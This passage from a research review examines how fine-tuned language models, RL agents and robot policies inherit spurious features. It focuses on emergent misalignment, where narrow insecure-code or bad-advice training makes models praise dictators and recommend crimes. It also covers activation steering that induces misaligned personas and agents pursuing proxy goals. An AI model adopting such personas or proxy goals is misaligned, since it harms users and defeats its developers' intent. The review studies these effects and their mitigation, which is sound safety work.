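Most of these networks have fewer than 400 million parameters, and they choose between two or three labels. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. These models wrote out their answers to school arithmetic problems, questions about a document and instructions with constraints. In either 10% or 90% of the training data, correct answers had an irrelevant property, such as containing a date.

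Shuieh and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate correct answers, with DPO and KTO, which also use incorrect answers. Supervised fine-tuning did better on most of the document questions, with accuracies of around 40% to 48% compared with 30% to 34%, while DPO and KTO did better on arithmetic. Increasing the degree of spurious correlation from 10% to 90% often lowered accuracy, but in some arithmetic settings it made little difference or raised accuracy. Larger models may have been more robust, though the researchers call this inconclusive.

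Stable accuracy is weak evidence here that a model ignored the spurious feature. In one arithmetic setting, the correct solutions always contained "the", "number" or "in". A model could learn to use these words in every solution and still get the sums right, whereas a classifier that follows word overlap on HANS gets half the examples wrong. The models could presumably do school arithmetic before the experiment, so they resemble pretrained networks on Waterbirds more than BERT on MultiNLI.

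Some evidence suggests that extractability matters beyond supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the approach of Lovering and colleagues to reinforcement learning and reports a similar bias.

Pretraining can also make the wrong association easy to use. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, argue that language models learn from their pretraining text which events tend to go together, and that these associations interfere when a question calls for pure logic. To counter this, they replace each event in a question, such as "the husband sets the alarm", with a randomly chosen letter. Models with about 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on only 100 such examples, outperformed both conventionally fine-tuned models and larger models on two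 reasoning benchmarks, including on questions about unfamiliar events.

This suggests that a model can learn a reasoning task from very little data once its inherited associations no longer interfere. However, a separate language model, GPT-4o mini, rewrites the questions in both training and testing, so the smaller model never has to find the logical structure in ordinary language. Inherited associations may also matter in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow, flawed task leads to broadly harmful behaviour.

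## Fine-tuned language models and the traits they had before fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is the most closely studied case of unintended generalization in fine-tuned foundation models. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 6,000 such examples are enough to make an aligned model praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code.

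As a control, Betley and colleagues presented nearly identical vulnerable code as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared with this version of the data, so the difference probably comes from what the examples imply about their author's intentions.

A second language model measures the effect by scoring each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 preregistered questions. Rates from different sets of questions are therefore not comparable.

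Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, treat the effect as a spurious correlation. Writing insecure code is the task, and the malicious persona behind the examples is the spurious feature. They write the probability of an answer y to a prompt x as a sum over the personas p that the model might adopt:

P(y | x) = Σₚ P(y | x, p) P(p | x).

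Fine-tuning can make insecure code more probable by making the malicious persona more probable. Nothing in the training data limits this change to programming questions, so P(p | x) can rise for every prompt. In the control, a teacher persona becomes more probable instead, and its answers on other topics are harmless.

Every example in the insecure-code data has both the task and the persona, like an image dataset in which the spurious feature and the label are 100% correlated. As in the starting-weights theorem, the data don't determine which of the two the model learns, so what the model contained before fine-tuning matters.

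### Finding the persona before fine-tuning

Nadaf looked for the persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model. The model wrote an answer, then processed it twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical both times, any difference in the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally for each word) should reflect how the speaker was described rather than what the answer said.

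The activations have 5,120 dimensions. Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of the difference, and repeated this for four subjects, including code and sport. The resulting subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. About 82% of what the subspaces shared lay outside a similar subspace for writing style.

Nadaf then removed the subspace while fine-tuning the model on narrow harmful data, or added it to the model without any fine-tuning:

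| Intervention | Broadly misaligned answers | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% with a random subspace |
| Remove it from the weight gradients throughout fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% without removal |
| Add it to the activations of the original model | Up to 45.4% | No misalignment with a random vector |

Fine-tuning alone led to 27.7% misaligned answers. Adding the subspace to the original model had a larger effect, and at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. Since this involved no harmful training, it is good evidence that the model could already produce broad misalignment.

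The result of removing the subspace is harder to interpret, because the model also stopped learning the narrow task. Its score for following the harmful training data fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character. The control is also rather weak, since four random directions probably carry much less of the information the model uses than the removed subspace does.

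When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model was generating answers, misalignment fell by just 36%. The subspace seems necessary for the misaligned behaviour to form but accounts for only part of it afterwards.

It is also unclear when the model acquired this persona. Nadaf worked with a model that had already been trained to follow instructions and behave safely, so the inherited persona could have come from either the original pretraining or this later stage.

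### What the first step of fine-tuning does

Nadaf also measured whether a single step of fine-tuning already makes misaligned answers more likely. Let M be the average log-probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers minus that of similar aligned ones, and let L be the loss on the fine-tuning data. With the Adam optimizer, the first step goes in the direction −sign(∇L), so its immediate effect on M is proportional to

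R = ⟨∇M, −sign(∇L)⟩.

R was positive for insecure code, and on average about 7% lower when the same code had an educational framing. It also predicted how much M would change for each question over 375 steps, with a correlation of almost 0.8. But by a version of R that ignores step size, ordinary chat data pushed the model towards misaligned answers more than insecure code did, so most of the initial effect is not specific to harmful data.

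The generated answers didn't reproduce the original control result either. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of cases, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational version. In another comparison, a mixture of bad data from four subjects produced 26.9% misaligned answers and a benign mixture of the same size produced 1.0%, so harmful content clearly mattered. In this model, the evidence for an existing persona is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the data's implied intent activates it.

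### Persona features and the texts behind them

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar structures in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of 131,000 or more. Many of these features have a recognizable meaning.

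For each model, they compared a version fine-tuned on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security with one fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject. This removes changes caused only by the subject. After the harmful fine-tuning, features related to jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions), sarcasm and manipulation were more active, and features related to refusals, empathy and being an assistant were less active.

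The experiments tested what the features do by changing the activations h to h + αd, where d is the feature's direction and α the strength of the intervention. In models without harmful fine-tuning, about a fifth of the selected features induced misalignment. The most effective was a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, which led to 62% misaligned answers, whereas harmful fine-tuning led to at most 35%. Random features from the same ranking almost never induced misalignment. Strengthening a feature for describing oneself as an assistant reduced misalignment in a medically fine-tuned Llama from 22.9% to 1.7%.

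Vetter and colleagues then looked for the origin of the features that had induced misalignment. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated these features. The top documents commonly included fan pages about villains, material on coercive control, and sarcastic political opinion. This evidence is indirect because the models' pretraining data isn't public, and a document can activate a feature without having contributed to learning it.

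Fine-tuning on the human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. After the texts were cleaned and paired with suitable prompts, the highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in Gemma 3, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on new prompts and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote with the same documents as inspiration led to 10.4% misaligned answers and less than 10% incoherent ones. New pairs based on random documents led to only 4.0% misaligned answers, so both the content and the form of the training data matter.

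The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant role rather than create a new one. If so, text that already looks like an assistant's answer would do this more efficiently than a web page about a villain. Their experiment can't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of machine-written prose.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report a result that suggests the format matters. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on human answers to chemistry questions from StackOverflow, and it became broadly misaligned. The most downvoted answers had a larger effect than the most upvoted ones, but both caused some misalignment. Most of the upvoted answers were presumably good, so part of the effect may be a general loss of earlier safety training, not the adoption of a malicious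 persona.

### Predicting which questions will get bad answers

Misaligned models answer some questions much worse than others. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model's activations before fine-tuning could predict these differences. For question i, with activations aᵢ, they calculated

(aᵢ · dⱼ)²

for 150 directions dⱼ and used a sparse linear regression to predict how harmless the answers would be after fine-tuning. On questions left out of the fit, the regression explained 20% to 50% of the variation. It worked with activations from the instruction-tuned model and also with those from the original pretrained one.

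This result is consistent with an inherited tendency but is weak evidence for one. Activations also encode the topic of a question, and a question about weapons probably gives any badly behaved model more opportunity to cause harm than a question about recipes. The regression could rely on this difference without detecting anything specific to the model. The choice of fine-tuning data also affected which questions got bad answers, so the starting model alone doesn't determine the outcome.

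### Is it only overtraining?

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) offer a possible rival account in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They claim that emergent misalignment is an avoidable artifact of continuing to train after the model has nearly learned the task. They fine-tuned 12 open models separately on insecure and secure code, and counted a model as emergently misaligned if the insecure version scored significantly worse on 240 unfinished sentences about topics such as deception and power.

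Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion), became misaligned with both random seeds. Three more did with one seed. In five of the seven affected runs (71%), stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the improvement on the task. The researchers couldn't stop GPT-4o's training early, but reducing the learning rate to 3% of the default eliminated 76.5% of its misalignment and kept 97.7% of its task performance.

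With medical advice, by contrast, all 12 models became misaligned, on average after making 38.6% of their progress on the task. Stopping training early enough to avoid this always lost more than 10% of task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to how closely reckless medical advice relates to the test's questions about harm. The overtraining explanation therefore applies mainly to insecure code. Zhang and colleagues also found that misalignment generally increased as training loss fell. They tried different learning-rate schedules, but no run learned the data equally well with much less misalignment.

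The two accounts are compatible even for insecure code, because they address the timing of misalignment and the form it takes, respectively. A persona could already be in the model and become noticeable only late in training. Nadaf's first-step result is consistent with this, since small changes in probability can accumulate for some time before they affect the sampled answers.

Longer training on Waterbirds instead made a pretrained network more accurate on the worst group, presumably because it learned from the few birds on mismatched backgrounds. The insecure-code data contains no such counterexamples, so further training can only strengthen what the model has already learned.

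Schreiber and Goldstein also consider whether fine-tuning erodes the alignment that earlier training gave the model, an explanation that competes more directly with the persona account. They found that models that started out more aligned lost more alignment (a correlation of −0.60), but caution that these models may just be more sensitive to fine-tuning in general. The weaker assistant features that Vetter and colleagues observed would also fit the erosion explanation.

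The erosion of safety training probably doesn't fully explain the misalignment, because Nadaf's benign mixture led to hardly any. Zhang and colleagues also found that most misaligned models' answers differed significantly in harmlessness from those of the original pretrained model, so fine-tuning didn't simply restore its behaviour. But this comparison is rough, because a pretrained model hasn't been trained to answer questions. Under both explanations, the misaligned behaviour would be inherited from the pretrained model, either as an active persona or as what remains without safety training.

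### Blocking a persona without deleting it

If a persona is a spurious feature, one could try to stop fine-tuning from relying on it without removing it from the model. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues developed GRASP to do this. It works with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights W and learns a small correction ΔW.

They assume that the persona pushes the weights in the same direction in every training example, while the task pushes them in many different directions. Insecure code, for instance, can allow database attacks, cause memory errors or contain passwords. The persona's effect on a weight matrix then has the form u vᵀ, which adds direction u to the output when direction v is present in the activations.

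Any matrix can be split into such pairs, ordered by strength (a singular value decomposition). Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the strongest pair in ΔW, written u₁ and v₁, satisfies

|u₁ · u| |v₁ · v| ≥ 1 − 2m/(a√r) − ε.

Here m is the size of the average task gradient, a is the size of the persona gradient, r is the number of directions the task is spread over, and ε is an error that shrinks as the dataset grows. If the persona gradient is five times as large as the average task gradient and the task covers 16 directions, the product is at least 0.9 for a large dataset, where 1 would be a perfect match.

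The method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. Find the strongest pair u₁, v₁ for each weight matrix, then discard the fine-tuned weights.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, but subtract from every gradient g its component along that pair, so that g becomes g − ⟨g, u₁v₁ᵀ⟩ u₁v₁ᵀ.

To a first approximation, this keeps u₁ᵀWv₁ at its starting value. The persona remains in the model, but fine-tuning can't make the model rely on it more through this pair. Last-layer retraining similarly leaves the background feature in place and changes only its weight, but it needs group labels and GRASP doesn't.

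| Fine-tuning data | Unintended behaviour: ordinary fine-tuning | Unintended behaviour: GRASP | Task score: ordinary fine-tuning | Task score: GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% misaligned | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.7% misaligned | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Right-leaning financial posts | 47.3% probability of a right-leaning answer | 39.7% | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

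The misalignment rates exclude incoherent answers. For code, the task score is the share of completions with a vulnerability. For medicine, it measures how closely the answers follow the bad advice in the training data.

Casademunt and colleagues' method, which removes concepts from the activations during fine-tuning, reduced misalignment on insecure code to 0.5% but lowered the task score to 84.8%. On medical advice, a similar method left more misalignment than GRASP (1.3%) but had a higher task score (2.85). Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also tried GRASP's projection with a direction based on labelled answers. Misalignment was 0.6% after one pass through the data but returned to 3.3% after two, so blocking the wrong direction, or too few directions, may only delay misalignment.

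These results are promising, though the misalignment was rare to begin with. Before fine-tuning, the model in the financial example scored 1.69 for the content of its financial advice and gave right-leaning answers with a probability of 33.6%. GRASP limited the damage from this dataset, but the original model was better on both measures.

The method also depends on the persona being the strongest influence on the weights. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that it should be, because a malicious persona surprises an aligned model more than programming does. If something else dominates the update, GRASP will block that instead, so inspecting the directions before using them is worthwhile.

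GRASP succeeded, whereas Nadaf found that removing the persona subspace from the gradients did nothing, probably because they removed different directions. Nadaf's came from activations before fine-tuning. When translated into weight changes, they overlapped no more than expected by chance with the directions that fine-tuning used. GRASP takes its directions from a completed fine-tune. It can therefore block the path by which the behaviour enters the weights, but its success doesn't show that the persona existed before fine-tuning.

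Interventions after training seem less promising. Nadaf edited the weights of a misaligned model to clear the persona subspace, but about 97% of the persona structure remained there, and bringing back the misalignment took no more steering than before. The kind of intervention also matters. In an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt that Nadaf cites, steering a smaller model away from the persona during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%.

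### Spurious associations in vision-language models

Some inherited associations cause errors without any fine-tuning. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied these associations in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. If someone in an image is carrying an umbrella, a model might answer that it's raining even though the sun is visible.

Nobody can list every association in such a model's pretraining data, so Yang and colleagues started from GPT-4o's mistakes. The model got 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions wrong, and automatic and human screening left 194 errors that seemed to result from a spurious feature. For each one, an image generator made ten pictures with the feature and ten without it. The researchers kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points more accurate without the feature.

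The 15 models tested all date from mid-2025 or earlier. On the original photographs, their accuracy ranged from 15% to 38%, below the 41% expected from guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, it ranged from 64% to 85%. The scores on the photographs are low partly because the questions were selected from those GPT-4o had got wrong, but the other models had similar difficulties. Warning the models about spurious features raised accuracy on the photographs from 16% to 42% for GPT-4o and from 38% to 52% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The models may therefore have had some of the relevant information without using it, much like a pretrained network on Waterbirds.

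Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on generated images with spurious features and tested them on associations that were not in the training set:

| Model and training | Photographs with a spurious feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B, no fine-tuning | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, fine-tuned | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no fine-tuning | 35.2% | 81.2% |
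| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 78.4% | 67.2% |

The researchers suggest that models can learn a general skill of ignoring misleading features. However, the obvious answer was always wrong in this training set, so the models may instead have learned to avoid obvious answers. That would also explain why they got worse at ordinary questions. Adding ordinary questions to the training set reduced both the gain and the loss.

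### How far the analogy with image classifiers goes

The analogy works well in one important respect, because both candidate behaviours exist before fine-tuning. On the test Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used, the original model already wrote vulnerable code in 39.9% of cases. Nadaf and Vetter and colleagues produced broad misalignment by changing the activations of models that had not been fine-tuned on harmful data. Similarly, a network pretrained on ImageNet has usable features for birds before it sees Waterbirds, and it can come to rely more on the background than on the birds.

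Emergent misalignment has no equivalent of the four groups in Waterbirds. A minority group would need examples that pair the task with a different persona, and the original dataset contains none. The educational version of the dataset changes the persona in every example rather than a few. Researchers also can't report worst-group accuracy, only misalignment rates that depend on the choice of questions, judge and threshold. They have to intervene on the model's activations to find out what it represents, because they have no groups to balance when refitting the last layer.

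The core feature is also harder to define. A bird's species determines the correct label regardless of background, but no label specifies how far a model should generalize from insecure code. When a model is fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, the intended task is itself a kind of misalignment. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues concede that the task and the misalignment can't be cleanly separated, so they count a model as successful if it gives bad medical advice and behaves well elsewhere.

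Finally, emergently misaligned models do not always pursue a goal competently. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues found that fine-tuning on insecure code produced 59.1% misaligned answers when they counted incoherent ones, but only 4.0% when they didn't. Even a coherent answer that praises a dictator is little evidence that the model would work towards a goal over many steps. Goal misgeneralization also requires correct training feedback, whereas these models learned from deliberately bad examples. Emergent misalignment is therefore better evidence about which inherited traits fine-tuning can bring out than about how a model comes to pursue the wrong goal.

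## Agents trained from scratch and agents built on pretrained models

The standard demonstrations of goal misgeneralization use video-game agents that start from random weights. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained such agents on modified games from Procgen, a suite that generates its levels automatically. The agents see only the screen's pixels and learn by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely.

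### CoinRun and other games

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Its only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right end. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

They then trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Randomizing just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin, and randomizing more helped further. The 240 counterexamples in Waterbirds weren't enough for networks trained from scratch, but 2% of the usual 100,000 training levels is 2,000, and a coin is probably much easier to recognize than a bird. The agent is more like the networks trained on Dominoes, which learned the core feature as long as the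 correlation was below 100%.

An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it sometimes, so these results should be compared with a baseline. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) also repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's reward. But when the coin's position varied over the last 20% of the level during training, their agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

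Variety in training helped less in a maze where the agent, a mouse, had to find cheese. Langosco and colleagues first kept the cheese in the upper right corner, and the agent learned to go to that corner. When they placed it anywhere within a region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

In a second maze, the goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. At test time the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is an error only if the designer meant "line" rather than "yellow", and the training data are consistent with both.

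An agent can learn a proxy that doesn't perfectly match the intended goal in training. Langosco and colleagues also rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though it needed only half of the keys.

Shah, Varma and colleagues found a similar pattern in a game where shields protect the agent from monsters but only apples earn a reward. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are nearly always around, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this.

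Researchers designed most of these experiments to produce the failure, so the results give little evidence of how common it is. Shah, Varma and colleagues also describe a case that nobody had planned. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the partner visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though it could observe its own negative rewards.

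Low reward alone doesn't show that an agent is pursuing a proxy goal, because the agent may have become incompetent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore also measures how well agents achieve the proxy goal in levels where it differs from the intended goal, and finds that the failing agents are still capable of pursuing the proxy.

### What these agents represent

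Unlike an ImageNet-pretrained network on Waterbirds, the CoinRun agent started with no information about its core feature, the coin. It could learn about the goal only from a reward, which it received when the coin, the wall and the end of the level were all in the same place. The agent may still have represented the coin in some form, since Hermann and Lampinen found that colours can be linearly readable even in an untrained network.

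Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent's critic responded to the coin. The critic estimates future reward and guides the training of the actor, the part of the network that chooses actions. The researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference.

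They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through it and kept going in all 114 cases. So the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, while the actor had learned a different proxy, moving right, even though the two share most of their layers and trained on the same levels.

These experiments test whether the network uses the coin, not whether it represents the coin. A linear readout of the coin's position would help test for a representation, but Langosco and colleagues don't report one. They did calculate how sensitive the critic's estimate was to each pixel. It was at least as sensitive to the end wall as to the coin, so the coin may have had some influence. *Understanding RL Vision* applies several interpretability techniques to another CoinRun agent trained with the coin at the end. In such an agent, a unit that seems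 to detect coins might be detecting the wall beside them.

Shah, Varma and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the model is capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little tuning would teach it the task much faster than training from scratch would. If the CoinRun agent has no usable feature for coins, it might need a lot of retraining, and its failure would be partly due to a lack of capability. Neither paper reports how quickly a misgeneralizing agent learns to collect coins that have moved.

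The evidence for a goal representation is better in mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identifies 11 of 128 channels, about halfway through the network, that track the cheese. Replacing their activations with those from another maze changed the agent's behaviour if the other maze had its cheese in a different place. The agent therefore represented the cheese's location and used that representation to some extent, although it was also drawn to the top-right corner. An agent needs such channels less if its goal never moves in training, so this result may not apply to the CoinRun agent. Trim and Grayston (2024) found features for walls and pathways in a maze agent that consistently moved to the top right even when there was no goal.

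The features an agent learns from scratch also may not match the concepts people use to describe its behaviour. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) follows up on the maze with the yellow line and attributes an apparent preference for shape to the colour channel the agent happened to use to detect its goal. Screens produce yellow from red and green light, so an agent that relied on the green channel would presumably see a yellow gem but not a red line. Consistent with this, agents' choices between a green line and a red line predicted their choices between the yellow gem and the red line.

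### Prompted and fine-tuned language models

Shah, Varma and colleagues also give an example that involves no reinforcement learning. They prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, with ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had two unknown variables, and the model asked for both values before answering. The prompt also told the model to answer once it had all the values.

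Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well, but it asked a redundant question when there were no unknowns. For instance, when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the correct answer only after the user had answered that question. Shah, Varma and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking at least one question before answering.

The examples didn't change Gopher's weights, so they could only select among behaviours the model had already learned, whereas the CoinRun agent had to learn both its skills and its goal from the game. Gopher's success with one and three unknowns suggests that it could usually tell a variable from a number, so it probably had the core feature. It is more like a pretrained network that can recognize the bird but still relies on the background. The prompt also stated the intended rule in words, which isn't possible with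 an agent that sees only pixels.

InstructGPT is closer to current practice, because its developers fine-tuned a pretrained model, GPT-3, on human feedback to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice, while the original GPT-3 continued with more questions. Shah, Varma and colleagues speculate that few harmful questions came up in fine-tuning, so the goal "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But the people giving feedback were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred harmful answers. In that case the feedback itself was wrong and this isn't goal misgeneralization. Shah, Varma and colleagues leave the question open.

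### Robot policies that ignore their instructions

Recent experiments on agents built on pretrained models mostly involve robots. A vision-language-action (VLA) model starts from a pretrained vision-language model and often adds a separate network, called the action expert, to output movements. VLA models usually learn by imitating demonstrations instead of by reinforcement learning. The core feature is the instruction, and the spurious feature is anything in the image that predicts the task, such as the camera angle.

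*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes from many sources. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can. Both tasks occur in the collection, but in different sub-datasets. The policies had presumably learned to associate the look of the scene with the Coke task.

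To explain this, Xing and colleagues consider two sub-datasets that share no tasks and no viewpoints. If task and viewpoint are independent within each one, the normalized mutual information between them over the whole collection is

I = 4/(C + 4),

where C adds up the entropies of task and viewpoint in both sub-datasets. With one task and one viewpoint in each, C is 0 and I is 1, a perfect correlation. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, C is 8 bits and I falls to 1/3. The viewpoint still reveals which sub-dataset an image comes from, but no longer which task to perform, so the policy has to use the instruction as well.

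They tested this with π0, a VLA model that had already trained on large robot datasets. On a real robot, they fine-tuned it on two instructions, each filmed from its own camera angle, then swapped the angles:

| Fine-tuning data | Degree of shortcut use | Success rate with swapped angles |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one angle each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus a third object filmed from both angles | 0 | 0.75 |
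| The same two objects, plus artificial images from the other angle | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The data with the third object never paired either of the original instructions with the other angle, but they did show π0 that the angle doesn't determine the task. In simulation, more varied data also reduced shortcut use in MiniVLA, a smaller VLA model, and in Diffusion Policy, which takes no instructions. Xing and colleagues describe both as trained from scratch, though for MiniVLA this may mean only that it had no earlier robot training. They used different settings for each model and warn against comparing the scores, so the experiment can't show whether pretraining helped.

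Ordinary benchmarks may miss the problem. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a VLA model trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that received them. *APT* (2026) gives a simple explanation. Let ε be the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. The lowest achievable loss without the instruction then satisfies

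L(image only) ≤ L(image and instruction) + ε.

If two instructions are equally common and the image identifies the correct one 99% of the time, ε is only about 0.08 bits. *APT* argues that training from a randomly initialized action expert is therefore biased towards the simpler policy that ignores language. The bound shows that ignoring language increases the loss only slightly, but it doesn't show that training will produce such a policy.

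### How much different kinds of pretraining help

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, come closest to testing this claim. They trained several VLA models on the same two tasks in a simulator called RoboTwin. The robot had to put a cube on a mat to its left or right, as instructed. In the 400 training episodes, the background was always brown for the left and white for the right. In a second simulator, LIBERO, the camera angle gave away which of two tasks to perform. These are the results when cue and instruction conflicted, in percent and averaged over three runs:

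| Model | RoboTwin: followed the cue | RoboTwin: success | LIBERO: followed the cue | LIBERO: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| SmolVLA with a random action expert | 100 | 0 | 17 | 4 |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language model | 100 | 0 | 45 | 4 |
| π0 | 100 | 0 | 99 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

SmolVLA always followed the background when its action expert was randomly initialized and never did when the action expert was pretrained. But pretraining raised the success rate only from 0% to 5%, so in 95% of episodes the pretrained version successfully followed neither the background nor the instruction. The effect of pretraining on LIBERO is less certain, because results with a randomly initialized action expert varied widely between runs.

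Pretraining doesn't reliably prevent the shortcut, either. π0 and π0.5 had also learned from robot data beforehand, yet they followed the cue almost every time. The choice of vision-language model mattered too, and models with higher general benchmark scores didn't necessarily produce policies that relied less on the shortcut. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest average benchmark score of the models tested, but the policy built on it often took the shortcut.

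To see where the shortcut arises, Gerigk and colleagues compared the activations h(x) that produce the movements in a conflicting situation x with two averages from training. One average, c_task, comes from episodes with the same instruction and the other, c_cue, from episodes with the same cue. The action margin is

m(x) = (‖h(x) − c_task‖ − ‖h(x) − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖.

The measure is positive when the activations are closer to those for the cue. Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, it had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often the robot followed the cue. Blocking the flow of information from the image or the instruction at one layer at a time showed that the image pushed the activations towards the cue in early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction largely reversed this in later layers. In models prone to the shortcut, the instruction reversed it only weakly or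 pushed the activations further towards the cue.

They also developed a training method, task scrubbing, in which a small classifier learns to identify the task from the visual features while the visual part of the model learns to make that classifier fail. On LIBERO, this reduced π0's use of the shortcut from 99% to 0% and raised its success rate from 0% to 48%. A linear classifier fitted afterwards could still identify the task from the visual features, so the model relied less on the spurious feature but still encoded it. The method was less reliable on π0.5, where one of three runs still used the shortcut about 90% of the time.

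*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents another method, which trains policies to predict those features of future images that don't depend on the visual setting. The policies averaged a 69.1% success rate on a benchmark of visual and other changes, 11.4 percentage points above the best alternative.

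### Comparisons that are still missing

None of these studies trained the same agent both entirely from scratch and from a fully pretrained model on data with a planted shortcut. Gerigk and colleagues varied only the action expert's starting weights, so even their least pretrained SmolVLA could already relate images to words. *VLM4VLA* (2026) compares fully random with pretrained weights in the same robot policies. The policies trained from scratch did much worse on two benchmarks at every model size. But the benchmarks measure general performance, so the gap could come from weaker skills or from reliance on the wrong feature.

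Robot training can also damage a policy's pretrained knowledge. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports a significant loss of this knowledge when the action expert's gradients flow back into the vision-language model. Blocking those gradients and training the vision-language model on a simplified version of the actions greatly reduced the loss. The policies still sometimes ignored instructions, which the paper attributes to correlations in the training data. A pretrained agent may therefore fail because it lost a feature during fine-tuning, never learned to use the feature, or both.

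Training a reinforcement learning agent on one goal and then on another is a small-scale version of pretraining followed by fine-tuning. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with maze agents that pursue objects of a particular colour and shape, and tries to predict from their training history which objects they will pursue in new situations. It is hard to find a comparable experiment in which researchers plant a proxy goal in a language-model agent during reinforcement learning and then test the agent where the proxy and the intended goal conflict.

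## Which setting better represents a fine-tuned foundation model

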